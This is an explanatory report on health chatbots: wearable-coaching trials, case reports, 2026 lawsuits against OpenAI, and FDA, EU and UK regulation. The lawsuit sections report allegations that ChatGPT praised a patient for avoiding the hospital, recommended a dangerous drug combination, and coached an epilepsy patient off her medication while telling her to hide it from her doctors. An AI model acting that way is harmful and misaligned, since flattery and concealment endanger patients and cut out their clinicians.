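The health effects of coaching based on wearable data should be among the easier ones to test, because the device can record whether people walk more or sleep longer. Ahsan, Irfan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs*, tested a system designed for low- and middle-income countries. They gave 20 people a screenless wristband, made from about $13 of parts, and a WhatsApp chatbot that explained its readings in plain language. After four days, the participants understood their health data significantly better and paid more attention to their vital signs.

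These are effects on understanding and attention, not on health. All 20 people used the whole system. No comparison group used only the wristband, so it is unclear what people would have learned from it alone.

An LLM can also clearly explain a number that is wrong. In this system, an LLM estimated the wearer's heart rate from four seconds of raw sensor data, even when movement had made the signal noisy. On a test dataset it gave an estimate for every segment, while a standard program gave valid results for only about 70%. Ahsan and colleagues call this coverage rather than accuracy. The segments the standard program couldn't handle may be the ones where any estimate is least reliable, and a clear explanation of a bad estimate could do more harm than a gap in the data.

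A trial of coaching has to last long enough for health to change. HbA1c, the standard blood test for long-term glucose control, reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, so even perfect advice would barely change it in four days. People may also walk more in the first weeks with any new device and then lose interest, and just seeing their step count may make them walk more. The comparison group should therefore wear the same device without the chatbot.

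### Published case reports

In a case report, doctors describe a single patient. The report can establish what illness the patient had, but it is usually less reliable about why the patient acted as they did.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who had episodes of double vision after a heart procedure for atrial fibrillation. The doctor who performed the procedure called them harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. It answered that they were and that they usually went away by themselves. It also advised him to tell his doctor, but he stayed home.

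About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting symptoms.

The title blames ChatGPT, but the man might have stayed home without it. He had already thought of a stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. His question invited reassurance, as some did in the Oxford trial. When the doctors asked ChatGPT directly whether such symptoms could mean a stroke, it told them not to delay seeking care. His own doctor had also reassured him, and he did not follow either piece of advice to contact a doctor. The case is better evidence of how appealing a chatbot's answer can be, since he described the doctor's explanation as "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's as "valuable, precise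 and understandable".

The best-known case report is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by three doctors at the University of Washington. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He arrived at an emergency room with hallucinations and, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, said his neighbor was poisoning him. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when bromide was a familiar sedative.

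Doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* reports that the doctors could not verify the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked it a similar question, its answer included bromide. That can be a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, since bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products. Without a record of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the man made it clear that he meant to eat the substitute.

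OpenAI responded to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* by pointing to its terms, under which its services are not intended to diagnose or treat any health condition. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that OpenAI also said it was training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

The 2026 lawsuits describe worse outcomes, but their evidence is weaker because a complaint is one side's account, and the lawyers who write it choose which messages to quote. Courts would still have to decide whether ChatGPT's answers caused the harm.

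The case most relevant to connected records involves Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida who had uploaded X-rays and lab results to ChatGPT. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he began having dizzy spells in June 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover at home in a recliner. It allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave" when he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital.

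On 13 July he nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. Hours earlier, the complaint says, ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous".

The complaint quotes a hospital doctor's note: "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)." If the quotation is accurate, a doctor who examined him rejected the chatbot's diagnosis. The cause of the clots is less clear. His doctors reportedly blamed his lack of movement, but they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms, in which case the first clots may have formed before he began staying in the recliner. If so, ChatGPT's advice would not have caused those first clots, though it could have made his condition worse and delayed treatment. Emergency medics had also seen him after a dizzy spell on 8 June and told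 him his condition appeared stable.

The complaint also cites research as showing that ChatGPT products "routinely miss high-risk medical emergencies". The research is apparently the January test of ChatGPT Health, whose results don't support so broad a claim.

Winters sued OpenAI on 22 July 2026 and sought to block its new health tool, which OpenAI released to the wider US public the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). The events described in the suit predate the tool and involved an older model, GPT-4o, so they are not direct evidence about the current product. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

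The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes a suit against OpenAI as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. But two months before that suit, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an overdose in May 2025, had made a similar claim. They allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax, a prescription sedative, with kratom, an herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) adds that the fatal combination included alcohol. Two important questions are whether ChatGPT had any information about the alcohol and what Nelson would have taken without its advice.

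In October, the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who had died earlier in the year, also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for stopping the drug keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports allegations that the schedule took 25 days and that ChatGPT told her to hide it from her doctors. If ChatGPT did give this advice, it was dangerous whether or not it caused her death.

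The cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). Such deaths can also happen to people who take their medication. The parents' claim is medically plausible because stopping an epilepsy drug raises the risk of seizures. No court has tested the claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

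Other suits concern mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a suit in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, accusing it of giving dangerous medical advice, among many other things. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. As evidence, the complaints are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

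### Stories of benefit

The ear infection in the Chinese diary study is a medical finding, like the bromide poisoning, but it is again uncertain how much the chatbots helped. The woman's doctor might have found the infection anyway, or it might have cleared up without treatment.

Some stories include both benefit and harm. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a doctor in training describes a patient who was worried about a mildly abnormal test result. A chatbot had prompted the patient to look at the result and ask about it, which the doctor welcomed, but it had also made a dramatic recommendation that the result didn't justify. If the result had been an early sign of disease, the same conversation would have been considered a success.

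The most impressive stories tend to involve rare diseases. Typically, a patient sees several doctors without getting a diagnosis, then gives years of test results to a chatbot, which names a disease that a specialist later confirms. Judging the chatbot's usefulness also requires knowing how many other diseases it suggested and how many unnecessary tests those suggestions led to. The earlier doctors may also have contributed more to the diagnosis than the chatbot did, by ruling out common causes. Nobody checked the diagnoses of the people who told Gallup that AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier.

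### Why these stories don't yield a rate

Cases become public when doctors write them up, lawyers file suits or journalists report them, and all three favor striking cases. Someone who waits a day too long on a chatbot's advice and then recovers has little to sue over and may never tell a doctor about the chatbot. People who get useful but ordinary answers probably won't tell a journalist.

The handful of known case reports and lawsuits is therefore compatible with very different rates of serious harm. About 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's January count. If one in a million of them were seriously harmed each week, about 12,000 people would be harmed a year. If the rate were one in a hundred million, the total would be about 120.

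*The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a medical journal editorial, describes dangerous chatbot answers, such as advice to give infants water. These examples don't show how many infants were given water as a result.

If 1 in 1,000 of those 230 million people dies each year, more than 4,000 die every week. Many of them will have asked ChatGPT about their health shortly before they died, but in most cases the timing may be a coincidence and the answer may have made no difference.

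The total number of users is also the wrong denominator for most questions, because it includes people who only wanted a healthier recipe. To find out how often chatbots delay urgent care, researchers would need to follow everyone who described a new symptom and asked whether to see a doctor, including those who turned out to be fine, and count how many got treatment for a serious condition too late. For benefits, the denominator would be everyone who took a chatbot's suggested diagnosis to a doctor, including those for whom it was wrong.

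A study of whether chatbots cause dangerous delays in care would need a comparison group, since people put off seeing a doctor for many other reasons. If dangerous delays happened to 1 in 1,000 people without a chatbot and 2 in 1,000 with one, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google's visit-preparation trial analyzed 802 people in total.

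Connected chatbots could make such research easier, because the company may hold both a user's conversations and their later hospital records. With users' consent, it could calculate what share of the people its chatbot told to wait were in an emergency room within a week. Both counts would come from the same group of people, though the result alone would not show what they would have done without the chatbot.

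## Health information or diagnosis: makers' claims and regulators' rules

A company that holds both its users' conversations and their hospital records could check how often its chatbot delays urgent care, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require this. The FDA regulates medical devices, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside its oversight. This is largely because of how makers describe their chatbots' purpose.

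### Intended use

US law defines a medical device by its intended use. The definition, quoted in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company could therefore sell the same heart sensor as a fitness product for pacing a run or as a medical device for detecting atrial fibrillation.

Only the claim about atrial fibrillation makes the device rules apply, and FDA expects more evidence for riskier devices. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker usually has to show that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. High-risk devices normally need clinical studies.

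FDA rules can apply differently to different parts of a single product. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature analyzes users' readings and writes wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

OpenAI describes Health in ChatGPT on its help page as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On the same page, the company invites users to select a lab result to learn what it means, and says ChatGPT may alert them when it detects a new trend in their data.

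According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, OpenAI also said the January version was designed to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". That is close to a definition of triage. When people describe symptoms, chatbots name possible causes and often advise where to seek care. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that such products work as triage tools in practice, regardless of their disclaimers.

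### Wellness products and decision-support software

The FDA revised two relevant policies on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Under one of them, the general wellness policy, the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products whose only purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The FDA adds that products covered by the policy have not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

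The revised policy lets wellness products use light sensors to estimate measures such as blood pressure, under certain conditions. But a product loses wellness status if its advertising, interface or functions mention specific diseases, include diagnostic thresholds or prompt clinical action. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

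This table applies those criteria to some invented replies.

| Reply | Within the wellness policy? |
|---|---|
| "You slept 40 minutes less per night this month." | Yes |
| "This reading is outside the usual wellness range. A professional's opinion may help." | Probably |
| "Your LDL of 150 is above the recommended level." | No, it applies a clinical threshold |
| "Your pulse pattern suggests atrial fibrillation." | No, it names a disease |
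| "Burning in your chest on the stairs could be angina. See a doctor this week." | No, it names a disease and urges clinical action |

A chatbot can go from the first kind of reply to the last in one conversation. Many of the things a connected medical record lets a chatbot do, such as explain a test result, fall outside the wellness policy.

The other policy concerns software that helps people make medical decisions. Congress has exempted some of this software from the device rules, but only if it advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyze medical images or signals from sensors. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations.

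A program that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and lab values can therefore be exempt from device regulation when a doctor uses it. But FDA says it counts as a device if it gives recommendations to patients or caregivers.

Even for doctors' software, the exemption may not cover analysis of data from connected devices. The FDA treats a single glucose result from a lab as medical information, but it treats a continuous sensor's repeated readings as a pattern, and software that analyzes the pattern is still a device.

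The rules are therefore stricter for patients' software than for doctors' software, but FDA can decide not to enforce them for products it considers low-risk. One of its older policies does this for software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. Classic symptom checkers fit that description well, but it is less clear whether an LLM that reads years of medical notes and answers any question does.

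Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), however, finds that the revised decision-support policy is not a fundamental deregulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, criticize FDA for making such changes without asking for public comment, which they call unusual.

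### FDA's discussion paper

The FDA asked for comments in August, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sorts software functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information.

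Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA may treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. FDA also points out that a chatbot conversation may begin with general information and become more directive with each reply.

Careful wording would not lower the risk rating. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer can direct a patient's actions without words such as "recommend" or "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). FDA also counts sending everyone to the emergency department as a harm.

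FDA bases its approach to testing partly on how doctors are assessed. Developers would first run their product through standard tests of ten abilities, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The tests would check whether the product asks follow-up questions, settles on a diagnosis too early, or changes its answer when someone repeats a question. The shifting heart grades in The Washington Post's test are an example of that last problem.

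The FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model. For a connected chatbot, the test should include how it fetches and selects the patient's records, a step most published studies leave out.

None of this is policy yet. FDA describes the paper as a basis for discussion and leaves open which products count as devices and whether the agency has the legal power to carry out these ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites FDA's remark that "some or all" health uses of generative AI may not be the focus of its oversight. The proposed tests might therefore never apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

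Formal rules could be months or years away. FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance followed years later. Two FDA leaders have also resigned this year, Makary in May and his successor, Kyle Diamantas, with effect from 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper (2026) in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*. Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner.

It is unclear whether the FDA has ever authorized a generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, says the agency cleared an UpDoc product that uses an LLM in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol, so it and the spokesperson may disagree about what counts as generative AI.

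### Privacy after a patient shares a record

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and companies that handle records for them. It generally doesn't cover the copy of a record that a patient sends to an app she chooses. If the woman who stopped taking her statin connects her records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the copy at her clinic but not the one at OpenAI.

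OpenAI confirms in a June help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that HIPAA does not apply to the product. It instead promises that it encrypts connected data and does not use them to train its models or target advertising.

OpenAI has narrowed those promises. In June, its promise about advertising covered health conversations, memories and uploaded files as well as connected data, but the company now mentions only the connected data. It has also changed its rule on training. OpenAI won't train its models on the cholesterol result in the woman's connected record, but depending on her settings, it may train them on a conversation in which ChatGPT quotes that result.

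Users have some legal protection even where HIPAA doesn't apply. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and it requires many health apps to tell users about data breaches. However, a company can change its promises for the future much more easily than Congress can change a law.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European device law also starts from what the maker says a product is for, including in its promotional materials, so software intended for general wellbeing falls outside it. But it has no equivalent of the US exemption for doctors' software. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa (medium risk) or higher, and an independent body must check the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale.

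The rules in Great Britain come from older EU law, which puts much medical software in the lowest risk class. In that class, makers can declare for themselves that their product complies. The British regulator has said it plans to move many of these products into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

Privacy law differs more sharply. The EU and the UK give health data special protection no matter who holds it, so a technology company must still protect a record that the patient supplied.

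The record-connected products from the large American companies are still limited to the United States. In June, OpenAI let people in other countries join the waitlist for ChatGPT Health without medical records, but it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK and gave no reason on its help page. The product's lack of connections to European hospitals can't fully explain the exclusion, because people in other countries could sign up without such connections. Device rules and privacy law are plausible reasons, but OpenAI has not confirmed either.

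### Testing before release

After finding that ChatGPT Health repeatedly underestimated the urgency of an asthma attack, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that consumer health AI may need safety checks like those for medical devices. At a minimum, they want companies to show that a tool handles emergencies safely before millions of people use it with no clinician involved.

Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots even if their makers don't market them for health. That would cover chatbots that rules based on intended use leave out, but it could also make a regulator responsible for any program that can answer a medical question.

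*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It expects medical AI to improve access to care in underserved communities. The Chamber represents AI developers and device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules.

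Access to care is still a serious concern. Gallup's poll shows that some people turn to AI because they can't pay for a doctor's visit. Whether chatbots meet that need is a separate question that the poll doesn't settle, and the Oxford trial gives reason to doubt that they do.

Innolitics argues that a study before release examines only one version of a model, which may be out of date by the time the product is on sale. It would rather shift most of the effort to monitoring after release, which can catch failures that nobody predicted. The FDA is considering such a shift, and one of its pilot programs already lets some companies collect data from patients without prior FDA authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent.

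Models change quickly, and ChatGPT no longer runs on the one that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. But their test took only three days, so a company could run a similar one on every new model with little delay. A trial with real users takes longer, but the Oxford trial showed that simulated patients can't replace them.

A required test would also need a fixed format, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format can greatly change the measured rate of under-triage. If regulators let companies choose the format, each could pick the one that made its product look safest.

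Relying on monitoring exposes patients to errors before anyone finds them. Monitoring also works only if the company learns what happened to those patients.

Supporters of stricter oversight often also want monitoring, and Owens welcomed FDA's attention to it. The disagreement is mainly about whether monitoring should add to tests before release or replace some of them. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent FDA hundreds of comments.

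States have set differing requirements on chatbot disclosures, mental health and software that drafts doctors' notes (Horowitz, 2026). UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told MedTech Dive that companies could face a patchwork of state rules if the FDA doesn't lead.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025. Neither law requires a company to show that its chatbot reads a medical record correctly or recognizes an emergency.
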